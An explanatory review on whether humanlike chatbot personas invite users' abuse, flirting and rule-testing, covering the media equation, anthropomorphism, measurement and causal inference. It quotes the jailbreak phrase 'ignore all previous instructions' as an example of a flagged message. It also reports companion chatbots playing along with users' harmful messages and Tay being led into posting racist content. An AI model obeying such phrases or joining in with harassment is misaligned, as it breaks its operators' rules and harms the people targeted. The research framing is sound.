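# Does making chatbots more humanlike increase users' adversarial and sexual boundary testing?

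## What humanlikeness is, and why it might invite or restrain bad behaviour

Companies use chatbots, which are computer programs that converse in ordinary language, to answer customers' questions, help with office work and provide companionship. Developers give each chatbot a persona, meaning its identity, tone and manner. Some users insult chatbots, flirt with them or try to trick them into breaking their rules. People who design personas therefore need to know whether making a chatbot more humanlike increases this behaviour, reduces it or changes which kinds occur.

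Suppose a parcel company is choosing between two versions of an assistant. The first is a text box headed "Delivery assistant", which tells a customer that his late parcel will arrive on Thursday. The second gives the same date from the same record, but it is called Maya, has a photograph of a smiling young woman, and displays "I hope you're having a good week" before the apology. This is the customer's third late parcel. Because Maya seems like a person, he might swear at her for letting him down, or he might hold back. He might also ask whether she is single, which would never occur to him with the text box.

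### Cues, impressions and three kinds of behaviour

The name, the photograph and the small talk are humanlike cues, which are features suggesting a person that a designer can add or remove. Perceived humanness is how humanlike users judge the chatbot to be, and it can differ from what the designer intended. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, make this distinction for robots. They treat humanlikeness as a property of the design, and anthropomorphism as people attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A humanlike design can fail to prompt that attribution because its cues are incomplete or clash with one another. People may also see intentions in a plain design that its designer never meant to suggest.

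If researchers ask users how human a chatbot seemed and then relate the answers to the users' behaviour, they have measured how users interpreted the chatbot. The results don't show how users would behave if the parcel company removed Maya's photograph.

Even the text box has humanlike cues, because natural language is itself one. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, distinguish cues that developers add on purpose, such as a name, a voice or an appearance, from those that are by-products of training. A language model learns from text that people wrote about their own lives and feelings, and it can reproduce that manner without being asked to. The parcel company is therefore choosing between fewer cues and more, and it controls only some of them.

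The behaviour needs dividing up too. Boundary testing is the umbrella term here for three things users do:

- Verbal abuse is insults, threats or degrading language aimed at the chatbot itself. Swearing about the parcel doesn't count, while swearing at Maya does.
- A sexual advance is a flirtatious or sexual remark, question or request aimed at the chatbot as if it were a possible partner.
- Adversarial probing is trying to make the chatbot break its rules, its persona or its composure.

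Designers have long faced these as distinct problems. In *How should my chatbot interact?*, Chaves and Gerosa (2020) reviewed 56 papers on text chatbots from before the current generation of language models, and listed responding to harassment and handling users' tests as separate tasks. A single cue could easily affect one behaviour without changing the others. A photograph of a young woman might attract sexual advances from people who don't want to insult anyone, and a claim that the assistant never loses its temper might attract only probing.

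### The media equation

The best-known reason to expect people to show chatbots ordinary manners comes from research at Stanford University in the 1990s. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass summed up years of experiments in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, which gave its name to the thesis that people respond socially to computers and media much as they respond to other people. The work on computers is known as Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. Its usual method was to take an established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and test whether the finding still held.

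One such finding is that people rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. Nass, Steuer and Tauber tested this on computers in 1994, and Evelien Heyselaar later reconstructed their procedure in detail. A computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, reported that the student had got eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. The student then rated the computer's performance on a long list of adjectives. Ten students did this on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. Those who used the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6 on an index of favourable opinion, against 4.5 for those who used the machine in the other room. The same-machine group's ratings of each adjective also varied less from student to student, which the experimenters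 took as a sign of white lies.

The result was striking because the computer had so few human features. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" and never "I", and expressed no emotion. Reeves and Nass explained the result by evolution. For nearly all of human history only living things behaved socially, so people developed fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour, and a machine that gives praise or asks for an opinion triggers those reactions. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called the response "mindless": people apply social rules without considering whether they fit. On this account, knowing that they are dealing with a machine makes no difference to how users respond, and experience with computers shouldn't weaken the effect either.

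A later experiment did not support that last claim. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants at a Dutch university. The average score was 5.7 on both the teaching machine and the other one, and the difference in white lies had also disappeared. The 1994 estimate was rough because each of the original groups had only ten people. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that a computer that behaved socially at all was a surprise in the early 1990s and no longer is. A weakness in her test, which she acknowledges, is that people today may assume all computers share data, in which case the participants in the other room may have been polite too.

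Age could partly explain the conflicting results. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, found no such effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but did find one in older adults, particularly those between 43 and 51. Heyselaar's participants were 22.7 years old on average, while the Stanford undergraduates of the early 1990s would by then have been approaching 50. Both experiments' results may therefore be correct for the generation tested, which would weaken an evolutionary explanation.

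A bare desktop computer is arguably a poor stand-in for a chatbot with a name and a face. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, a more personal, conversational writing style still increased users' sense that somebody was there, though the effects were generally smaller than before. But adding humanlike cues doesn't reliably restore the politeness effect. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Are People Polite to Computers?* lists one attempt to reproduce that effect, with robots in 2020, and marks it as failed.

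*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) still treats the thesis's core assumption as valid, though possibly with limits for desktop computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) accepts that people respond socially to machines, but notes that the original experiments typically used single sessions with simple, fixed-rule programs, unlike an assistant that adapts to its user over time. Akbulut and colleagues describe a revision that matters more to designers, in which people behave more or less socially depending on the cues a particular technology offers. Each cue might then affect how people treat the text box and Maya, whereas the original thesis implies they should treat both much the same, because both use language and that is enough to prompt a social response.

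Users' beliefs about what they are talking to also affect how they behave. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had 130 students discuss by text which salvaged items would matter most after a plane crash in the desert. All of them received replies from the same set of scripts, but some believed their partner was a computer program and others believed it was a student in the next room. Those who thought they were talking to a person wrote longer comments (about 35 words against 28) and made over four times as many statements that build or manage a relationship, such as compliments, advice and questions that deferred to the partner. Because the cues were identical, these differences came from the students' beliefs. People may well be social towards computers, but this experiment suggests that they are much less so than towards each other.

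### How people come to see a mind

The media equation describes a reaction but does little to explain why some machines provoke it more than others, or why some users react more strongly. In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo offered an explanation in their three-factor account of anthropomorphism.

Their first factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so when something resembles a human, they use that knowledge to fill in what they don't know about it. For instance, a humanlike voice leads a listener to infer a gender and a mood. Humanlike cues act most directly on this factor.

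The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and control one's surroundings. When a machine behaves erratically, people look for an explanation, and intentions come to mind most readily. Across five studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people anthropomorphised more when they had a stronger need for mastery, including when the object seemed unpredictable. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley describes how a driver reacts when a car won't start: "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it."

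Sociality motivation, the third factor, is the need for company. Lonely people are more inclined to credit pets and machines with mental states.

Only the first of these factors is largely a matter of styling. A developer can remove the name and photograph, and people may still see the chatbot as having a will of its own because it behaves unpredictably or because they are lonely. Two people can also see the same Maya quite differently.

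Mind attribution is the part of anthropomorphism in which people credit an agent with thinking or feeling. Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, review evidence that people ask two things about a mind. One is whether it can have sensations and emotions, which psychologists call experience. The other is whether it can form intentions and carry them out, which they call agency. People extend moral rights to things that seem capable of experience, because such things can suffer, and they hold things that seem capable of agency responsible for what they do.

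This makes "more humanlike" too coarse a description of a chatbot. Cues that suggest feelings ought to make users more protective of it, while cues that suggest it makes its own decisions ought to make them more willing to blame it. Maya's apology for the late parcel may have both effects, since it sounds like regret and an admission of fault.

### Three predictions

Some of this reasoning implies that humanlike cues will restrain boundary testing. If people apply social rules to machines, they should also apply the rules against insulting strangers and propositioning staff. Empathy should restrain them too, provided that they believe the assistant can have experiences. Users may also behave better if they feel watched. Waytz and colleagues cite experiments in which a picture of eyes reduced cheating, presumably because people want to look good to any mind that might be judging them. The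 weakest part of this case is the assumption that social rules carry over to machines. The prediction depends most on politeness carrying over, and that effect failed to replicate on desktop computers and robots.

Humanlikeness might instead invite abuse, because humiliation needs a victim who can feel humiliated. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) notes that the perceived mind that should lead people to treat a robot better also makes it a possible target for bullying. A similar argument seems to hold for sexual advances, since flirting makes sense only with somebody who might respond, although this is reasoning rather than an experimental result. The argument fits adversarial probing less well. A user can make an assistant lose its composure only if it appears to have some, but can look for loopholes in a rule without imagining any mind behind it.

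Perceived agency strengthens the case that humanlikeness invites bad behaviour. Waytz and colleagues report that an electric shock hurts more when someone delivers it on purpose, and that people judge intentional harms more harshly than accidental ones. A customer should therefore get angrier when a chatbot named Maya seems to have caused a delay than when a text box announces the same delay.

People swear at printers, which is an obvious objection to the prediction. Following Epley, one could reply that people attribute a kind of mind to a printer when it jams. That may be true, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because the same can be said of any object that people abuse. Researchers can avoid this problem only by measuring mind attribution separately, preferably before any abuse occurs. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people who have harmed someone may ease their guilt by seeing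 the victim as relatively mindless. Abusers who fill in a questionnaire afterwards might therefore report seeing little mind in the chatbot because the abuse itself had lowered their estimate.

The remaining prediction is that humanlike cues both invite and restrain bad behaviour. The chatbot looks social, but the usual social consequences of behaving badly seem absent, which can lead to disinhibition, meaning that people do or say what they would normally hold back. Maya's face and name give the customer the idea of insulting or flirting with her. He also knows Maya is software, so he expects that nobody will be hurt, answer back or think less of him. Some users would stay polite anyway, while others would enjoy being free to misbehave.

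There is some evidence that people do relax in this way. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. But making less effort to impress is very different from abuse, and it is a guess that one leads to the other. Shechtman and Horowitz's result is also a problem for this prediction. If knowing that the partner is a program removes most of the social behaviour, it may remove the temptation to misbehave along with the restraint. The prediction holds only if humanlike cues still influence people who know they are talking to a program.

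The parcel company could tell the three apart by randomly assigning customers to the text box or to Maya and asking them early in the conversation how much the assistant seems to think and feel. Restraint would lower the rate of insults and advances with Maya, and the rate would be lowest among customers who think it has feelings. If the rate fell equally for everyone, the apology might instead have calmed people down. Invitation would raise the rate, mainly among customers who think Maya has the most capacity to think and feel, and the abuse would be of a particular kind, such as mocking Maya's looks or trying to find out whether a remark had hurt. Generic swearing would be poor evidence of invitation, because people also swear at vending machines.

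If disinhibition explains the behaviour, Maya should receive more thanks and jokes as well as more insults and flirting, because humanlike cues encourage all kinds of social behaviour. Users should also behave better if they expect consequences. To test this, the company could tell half of each group that staff read the transcripts alongside customers' names. The warning should reduce abuse of Maya more than abuse of the text box. If abuse of Maya didn't change, the lack of consequences probably wasn't what had made users less inhibited.

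A persona could restrain some customers and provoke others, so an unchanged average would not show that it had no effect. It could also reduce insults but increase sexual advances, so the same prediction need not hold for all three behaviours. The company would have to allow for exposure too, meaning the amount of conversation in which boundary testing could occur. Maya's small talk makes conversations longer, and a customer who sends twice as many messages has twice as many chances to be rude.

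## Measuring humanlikeness and counting boundary testing

To compare Maya with the text box, the parcel company has to measure how humanlike each version is and how often customers insult, proposition or probe it. Researchers measure both in several ways, and the choice of method can greatly change the results. Published rates of boundary testing range from about 1% to over 40%, largely because researchers counted different things.

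### Measuring humanlikeness

Researchers usually measure perceived humanness with a questionnaire. On the Godspeed scale, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published for robots in 2009, people rate a machine from 1 to 5 between opposites such as "machinelike" and "humanlike", and researchers average the answers. The method is quick, but an average can't show whether users credited Maya with feelings or with making decisions.

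AnthroScore, a newer measure, uses people's own descriptions of the chatbot instead of ratings. A language model estimates how much better a human pronoun would fit each description than "it". "Maya apologised and promised to help" would probably score higher than "The tool displayed a date".

Both methods measure the user's impression. Developers can also measure the cues in the chatbot's own messages. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test that covers 14 humanlike behaviours in four groups: claiming to be a person, claiming to have a body, expressing inner states, and building a relationship with the user, for instance through empathy.

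The researchers wrote 120 opening messages that invite humanlike answers, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, which gave 960 simulated conversations per model. One language model played the user for five exchanges. Three others judged every reply, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them detected it. First-person pronouns were simply counted. Four leading models from 2024 had similar profiles, with relationship-building the most frequent group of behaviours. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so testing only single replies would miss many of them.

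To check that these behaviours affect real people, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,101 participants to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of the same model. One was instructed to behave in a very humanlike way and the other to avoid humanlike behaviour. The humanlike version scored 4 on the Godspeed scale and the plain one 3.25, and their AnthroScores also differed. Even the plain version scored above the Godspeed midpoint, presumably because language is itself a humanlike cue. The experiment shows that a model's wording changes how human it seems, but the instructions altered many behaviours at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

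The company could use AnthroBench to check whether Maya's messages really differ from the text box's. It would have to write new opening messages, because few customers ask a delivery assistant about its childhood, and because humanlike behaviour varied with the setting and was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The test covers only wording, so it would not account for Maya's photograph.

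Researchers partly choose what counts as humanlike behaviour. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) used a broad definition to sort ChatGPT's replies into 17 such behaviours. They counted "I apologize for the confusion" as social etiquette and "I see" as a hint of a body. They even included "As an AI language model", because the model is referring to itself, although the phrase reminds users that it isn't human. By this standard, almost any polite assistant is humanlike. The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but it doesn't show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the researchers picked half of their 2,000 logged replies for containing words such as "I" and "you".

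### Labelling abuse by hand

Automatic counts of abuse should be checked against human judgements. The most detailed set of these judgements for chatbots comes from *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), which used messages that people had sent to three systems: Alana v2, a social chatbot with a female voice on Amazon's Alexa; CarbonBot, a Facebook Messenger assistant with no stated gender that tried to sell carbon offsets for flights; and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist.

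Eight gender studies students labelled the messages, with at least three judging each one. They saw each message with the exchange before it and rated it from +1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (strongly abusive). For abusive messages, they recorded whether the target was the system, another individual or a group, and whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. They also chose one or more of eight types: general, sexist, sexual harassment, homophobic, racist, transphobic, ableist and intellectual (attacks on intelligence).

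Sexual harassment was the most common type, at about 40% of the abuse, followed by sexism at 19% and attacks on intelligence at 12%. The scheme covers verbal abuse and sexual advances well, but it has no category for adversarial probing, which would be hard to label from the wording alone. For example, Chaves and Gerosa describe a person who answered a campus guide chatbot's greeting with "moron", probably just to see what it would do.

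The students agreed much more on some questions than on others. Cercas Curry and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Question | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Is it sexual harassment? | 0.84 |
| Is it abusive at all? | 0.69 |
| Is it sexist? | 0.63 |
| Who is the target? | 0.61 |
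| How severe is it? | 0.46 |
| Is it explicit or implicit? | 0.26 |

The parcel company could therefore have some confidence in a finding that Maya receives more sexual harassment than the text box, but much less in a finding that it receives milder abuse. Labellers disagreed over some very common messages, for example over whether "wtf" was abuse or just surprise, and over how explicit "can i be your lover?" was. They generally assumed the user was a white heterosexual man unless the conversation suggested otherwise, and other assumptions might have led to different labels.

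Even with the same labels, the abuse rate depends on how researchers combine them. In ConvAbuse, 27% of messages had an abusive label from at least one student, while 20% of all individual labels were abusive. Neither figure measures the share of ordinary traffic that is abusive, because the researchers deliberately drew much of their Alana v2 and ELIZA sample from conversations containing offensive words, to give the students enough abuse to label. The students labelled everything from CarbonBot, and 6.7% of those labels were abusive.

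### Word lists and trained classifiers

Nobody can read every message, so companies use software to find the abusive ones. The simplest kind is a word list. In 2026, a leak revealed one inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the list flags profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and that a developer who analysed the code described the result as a measure of whether users are getting frustrated. It may measure frustration well, but it would give a badly wrong count of abuse, because a programmer who swears at a bug isn't insulting the assistant.

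Precision is the share of messages flagged by such a list that really are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive messages that the list flags. Raising one usually lowers the other, as Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) found with a social chatbot on Alexa in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*. A narrow list of common offensive messages had a precision of 91.7% but a recall of only 64.4%. A wider list, which flagged any message containing an offensive phrase, caught every abusive message in the test sample, but its precision fell to 82.6%. The researchers used the narrow list to decide when the chatbot should react, so that it rarely rebuked an innocent user, and the wide one to count repeat offences.

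Those precision figures are high partly because the researchers checked only whether a message was overtly offensive. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) applied a stricter test to their own word list, which they ran on 777,453 English conversations with language models. They counted a flag as correct only if users were speaking in their own voice, to the assistant, and really doing what the category described. This excluded quotations, fiction, role-play, code and translation requests. By that standard, only 11.5% of profanity flags and 30% of insult flags were correct. Flags for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model drop its rules, were correct 82.4% of the time, presumably because few people type "ignore all previous instructions" for any other reason.

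A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of matching fixed words. Cercas Curry and colleagues compared several methods on their ConvAbuse dataset using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Keywords scored 55, a commercial classifier called Perspective scored 74, and a language model they trained on ConvAbuse scored 89. That model scored 84 when they trained it on a similar number of Wikipedia comments instead, so examples from real chatbot conversations evidently help.

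A classifier can detect harassing content well and still be a poor measure of how often users harass the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues studied conversations labeled by OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects harassing content regardless of whom it targets. They checked 223 messages that the classifier had flagged and their word list had not, and found that only 8.1% targeted the assistant. In most of the others, users were asking the model to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. In ConvAbuse, by contrast, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system. A company can't assume that an error rate measured on one kind of chatbot will apply to another.

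Role-play causes the largest errors in counting boundary testing on companion apps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, collected 4,664 chat sessions from users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and found romantic or intimate role-play in 68% of them. The same words would be a sexual advance if sent to a parcel company's assistant, but these users were doing what the site offers. Counting sexual content as harassment would therefore misclassify most sessions on the site as abusive.

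*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's classifier to score conversations with companion chatbots, and treated high scores as evidence that users harass the chatbots. Users were usually the first to send harmful content. But users' and chatbots' scores for harassment and for sexual content did not differ significantly, as one would also expect if they were writing a scene together. The high scores may therefore not show harassment.

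### Users, conversations and messages

Once the company has decided what to count, it must decide what to divide by. Suppose 1,000 customers send its assistant 40,000 messages in 5,000 conversations, and 100 of those customers send 400 abusive messages across 200 conversations.

| Unit | Abusive | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Conversations | 200 | 5,000 | 4% |
| Messages | 400 | 40,000 | 1% |

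All three rates describe the same month. Brendel and colleagues, who study aggression towards chatbots, cite a figure of 10% of users, which is therefore compatible with someone else's figure of 1% of messages.

The choice matters most when a persona changes how much people talk. If Maya's small talk led customers to send 20,000 extra harmless messages, the message rate would fall from 1% to 0.67%, even though the same people had sent the same insults. Longer conversations can also raise the rate. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, Zeng and colleagues found that flags for hostile language such as insults and threats rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. To allow for both effects, the company could report all three rates and compare Maya with the text box at the same point in a conversation.

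Counting users requires knowing which conversations came from the same person, and public chat logs rarely include that information. The logs that Zeng and colleagues used have no user identifiers. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, has only scrambled internet addresses, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats its own user-level results from WildChat with caution. A company whose customers log in has better data for counting users than most researchers.

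### Published rates

The range of "10% to over 40%" that readers may see elsewhere comes from *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018). For the 10%, the paper cites Antonella De Angeli's research on conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky. The paper describes the figure as 10% of people's commentary, but Times Higher Education reported it as 10% of words, and added that 11% of conversations were pornographic. There would be far more abuse if it made up a tenth of all words than if it appeared in a tenth of all messages.

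| System | What the researchers counted | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models on a public test site, 2023 | Messages that mistreat the assistant, corrected for false alarms | 0.90% | Zeng and colleagues |
| The same site | Messages with any flag, uncorrected | 4.96% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Hotel chatbots | Abusive statements | 2.8% | Chaves and Gerosa |
| Hotel chatbots | Conversations with vulgar, indecent or insulting words | 4% | Chaves and Gerosa |
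| Alexa social chatbots, 2017 | Conversations with sexually explicit remarks | About 4% | Chaves and Gerosa |
| CarbonBot, 2019–20 | Labels marking a message as abusive | 6.7% | Cercas Curry and colleagues |
| An Alexa social chatbot | Conversations with some offensive content | Over 10% | Li and colleagues |
| Jabberwacky | Pornographic conversations | 11% | Times Higher Education |
| A female teaching agent | Students who abused it | Nearly 40% | Strait and colleagues |
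| Robots | Abusive online comments | Over 40% | Strait and colleagues |

The two highest figures are the least relevant to the parcel company. The one above 40% comes from online commentary about robots, which includes comments people wrote to one another rather than to a chatbot. The figure of nearly 40% is a share of adolescents in a classroom, not a share of messages. The other rates range from about 1% to 11%, and much of that spread comes from differences in definition and denominator.

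Some of the variation in abuse rates between systems must reflect who uses each one. Strait and colleagues compared 20 Twitter users who had abused a robot's account with 20 who had written to one without abusing it. Of the abusers' other tweets, 15% were abusive, compared with 3% for the other group. A chatbot that attracts more such people will receive more abuse whatever its persona. Zeng and colleagues applied one classifier to conversations from a single site, and the share containing harassment still ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another.

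Their corrected rate is the best available for language models, but it may be a poor guide to how people treat the assistants of 2026 in everyday use. The study appeared in September 2026, but its conversations date from April to August 2023, and many users had come to the site to test and compare models. This probably explains why jailbreaks (0.35% of messages) and pressure for sexual content (0.32%) were the largest categories after correction. Many of the jailbreaks were copies, with 6,403 flags coming from only 2,199 different texts. Zeng and colleagues suggest repeating the work on logs such as WildChat, which would bring in more ordinary conversations, though *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users dominate WildChat.

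### Why most flags can be wrong

When abuse is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the parcel company buys one with 95% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of harmless messages. It flags 380 of the 400 abusive messages in the example, but also 1,980 of the 39,600 harmless ones. Only 380 of the 2,360 flags, or about 16%, are right. If the company counted flags, it would report an abuse rate of 5.9% when the true rate was 1%.

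Counting by conversation or by user makes this worse, because one false alarm marks the whole conversation or person as abusive. If each conversation has eight messages and the errors are independent, about a third of harmless conversations will contain at least one false alarm, and the measured share of abusive conversations will be 36% when the true share is 4%. A harmless customer who sends 40 messages has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once.

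False alarms also hide differences between personas. If Maya doubled the true rate from 1% to 2% of messages, the share of flagged messages would rise only from 5.9% to 6.8%. The company could subtract the false alarms it expects, but the result depends heavily on the error rate it assumes. With 5.9% of messages flagged, assuming a specificity of 95% gives the correct rate of 1%, while assuming 94% gives a negative rate.

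The company would be safer having people check a random sample of the flagged messages from each version. Maya may change the number of flagging errors as well as the amount of abuse, since customers who joke with her will use more words that look like insults or flirting. The company should also sample the unflagged messages. Zeng and colleagues had a person read 29 messages that neither of their methods had flagged, and four were mistreatment (13.8%, with a margin of error from 5.5% to 30.6%). This sample is too small to establish a rate, but even the bottom of that range is six times their corrected estimate of 0.90%, so that estimate may be much too low.

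## Judging whether humanlikeness causes abuse

Suppose the parcel company counts carefully and finds that customers insult Maya twice as often as the text box. Unless it assigned customers to the two versions at random, it still can't tell whether Maya's humanlike cues are the reason. Angrier customers may have ended up with Maya, or her small talk may have given them more time to get angry. Much of the research cited for a link between humanlikeness and abuse has this weakness, because the researchers studied existing conversations or asked users about their own habits. Studies that did assign people at random have often used robots instead of chatbots.

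### The Cleverbot conversations

The most direct evidence for a link is a 2021 study of Cleverbot, a chatbot on a public website. The researchers collected 283 conversations and counted the abusive and sexual comments users made. Users made more of both when Cleverbot's behaviour appeared more humanlike.

Cleverbot suits this comparison because its behaviour varies widely. It stores what people type and answers a new user with something an earlier user wrote in a similar context, so its replies can range from exactly like a person's to nonsensical. The study compared conversations by how Cleverbot behaved, so the parcel company could use the result when considering Maya's wording, but not her photograph.

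The number of insults in a conversation is a count, and most conversations contain none. Researchers usually analyse such data with a count model, of which Poisson regression is the simplest:

log(expected insults) = a + b × humanlikeness + log(messages)

Here *b* measures how strongly humanlikeness is associated with insults. If *b* were 0.4, each extra point of humanlikeness would multiply the expected number of insults by about 1.5. The last term adjusts for exposure, so the model compares rates of abuse instead of totals.

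Without that term, longer conversations could be mistaken for ruder ones. If people sent four times as many messages when the chatbot seemed human, but were no ruder per message, those conversations would contain four times as many insults.

The adjusted model may still be inadequate, because it assumes that a user is as likely to be abusive in the second message as in the twelfth. That assumption probably doesn't hold, since hostile language more than doubled between those two points in Zeng and colleagues' logs. Poisson regression also assumes that the counts vary around the expected number no more than chance would produce. They vary far more than that because a few users are responsible for much of the abuse, and the model then makes weak evidence of a difference look strong. Negative binomial regression, a related method, allows for the extra variation.

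### Abuse can make a chatbot seem more human

Better statistics can't show whether the abuse or the humanlike behaviour came first. Cleverbot looks for what people have said after remarks similar to the user's, so it may well find an angry and very human retort when a user calls it an idiot, or flirtation when a user flirts. The abuse would then have produced the humanlikeness, and the two would be correlated even if a humanlike manner had no effect on users.

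Other chatbots also change in response to their users. In the companion-app conversations in *Illusions of Intimacy*, chatbots' harassing and sexual messages increased when users' did. The chatbots played along with harmful messages in 45–70% of cases, and in most situations they refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. Strait and colleagues describe a more extreme case. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot on Twitter called Tay, which had the persona of a cheerful teenage girl. Tay learned from its conversations, and within 16 hours abusive users had it posting sexist and racist messages. Anyone comparing Tay's first and last conversations would have found that a nastier chatbot received nastier messages, even though the users' abuse had caused the change in the chatbot.

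Cleverbot could also provoke abuse. Its stored replies include what earlier users typed, some of which was abusive, so a new user might receive an unprovoked insult and respond with another. In that case Cleverbot's rudeness would have caused the abuse, and a polite humanlike assistant such as Maya wouldn't have the same effect.

Differences between users can also make humanlikeness look like a cause of abuse. Someone who visits Cleverbot to provoke it is more likely to be abusive, and will probably also ask whether it is a girl, has a boyfriend or minds being a machine. Personal questions tend to get personal answers, which make the chatbot seem more human. Strait and colleagues' Twitter study supports the idea that some people bring their aggression with them, since users who abused robots were also more abusive in their other tweets. But the researchers looked only at the 50 tweets closest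 in time to each user's message to the robot, and they point out that the pattern could reflect either an aggressive personality or a temporary bad mood.

Moods matter for the parcel company because a late parcel can put a customer in a bad mood. People also tend to see intentions in machines that behave unpredictably, so an assistant that keeps giving the wrong delivery date might both seem more human and attract more insults. The errors would cause both effects, and removing Maya's small talk wouldn't fix either of them.

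The Cleverbot researchers warned against inferring causation because they hadn't manipulated any variables. A more detailed analysis of the same kind of data could narrow the possibilities, for example by checking whether users become abusive before or after a humanlike reply. That would help establish which came first, but it wouldn't rule out differences between users as the explanation, since someone who already intended to provoke the chatbot might take a few messages to start.

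### Offensive words about other people

Park, Jang and colleagues (2021) used a national survey of 645 people to study what leads chatbot users to swear and use offensive words. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to do so. But the offensive words targeted acquaintances the users disliked, racial and ethnic groups, and political parties rather than the chatbot, so the survey doesn't independently support the Cleverbot result.

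None of this is verbal abuse of the chatbot. A user who tells a chatbot that his neighbour is a moron is treating it as a listener, perhaps even a friend who will take his side. It makes sense that people would do this more with a chatbot that seems human, but that is no reason to expect them to abuse the chatbot itself. An operator may still care about racist messages and whether its assistant agrees with them, but that is a different problem from the one the parcel company has with Maya.

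The survey also had the same people describe both the chatbot and their own behaviour. Frequent users might see chatbots as more human and have more occasions to swear, and some respondents might be more willing than others to admit to swearing. Character also seems to matter, since Park and colleagues found that users' idealism, roughly the belief that one can always do the right thing without harming anybody, helped to explain who used offensive language.

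### Talking to people and talking to machines

In 2015 the psychologists Jennifer Hill, Randolph Ford and Ingrid Farreras compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations between people and the chatbot Cleverbot. People talked to Cleverbot for longer, but in shorter messages and with a narrower vocabulary. They also swore more with Cleverbot, whereas if humanlikeness encouraged abuse, one might expect them to behave worse with other people.

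This goes against the idea that humanlikeness invites abuse, but the comparison has many confounds. People usually send instant messages to somebody they know and will speak to again, whereas Cleverbot's visitors are anonymous and often want to see what it will do. Longer conversations again leave more room for swearing. Profanity is also a poor measure of abuse, since friends often swear without insulting anyone, and a user can proposition a chatbot without swearing.

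*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) is a more recent comparison and closer to the parcel company's situation. It compared users' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on language models. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality (for example, about 3.4 instead of 3) and 5.3% higher for grammar. Emotional intensity, such as frustration and urgency, didn't differ significantly.

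Zhang and Yu focused on the stage at which a human agent or chatbot works out what the user wants, typically the user's first message. This avoids much of the trouble with Cleverbot, because a chatbot that has barely spoken has had little chance to provoke anyone. Users seem to arrive less inclined to be polite to a chatbot than to a person. However, the company didn't randomly assign users to a person or a chatbot, so the two groups may have had different problems. Zhang and Yu also measured politeness rather than abuse, and a message like "Parcel late, where is it" would score low on politeness without being an insult.

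Both comparisons also have a limit that better data wouldn't remove, because they compare a human with a machine, while the parcel company is choosing between two machines. Shechtman and Horowitz's desert-crash experiment, described earlier, showed that people write differently when they believe they are talking to a person. Customers will know that Maya is software, so the name and photograph may do little to make them as polite as they would be to a member of staff.

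### A more humanlike chatbot may not seem to have more of a mind

Abuse could also depend on how much of a mind users think the chatbot has, and designers have less control over that than one might expect. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), researchers randomly varied a chatbot's design features and how sociable it was in conversation. In an analysis of about 2,400 people, the version with the most of both was rated 0.39 points more "humanlike" than the version with the least. Changing only one had roughly half that effect. But even the most humanlike version didn't significantly change how conscious, intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was.

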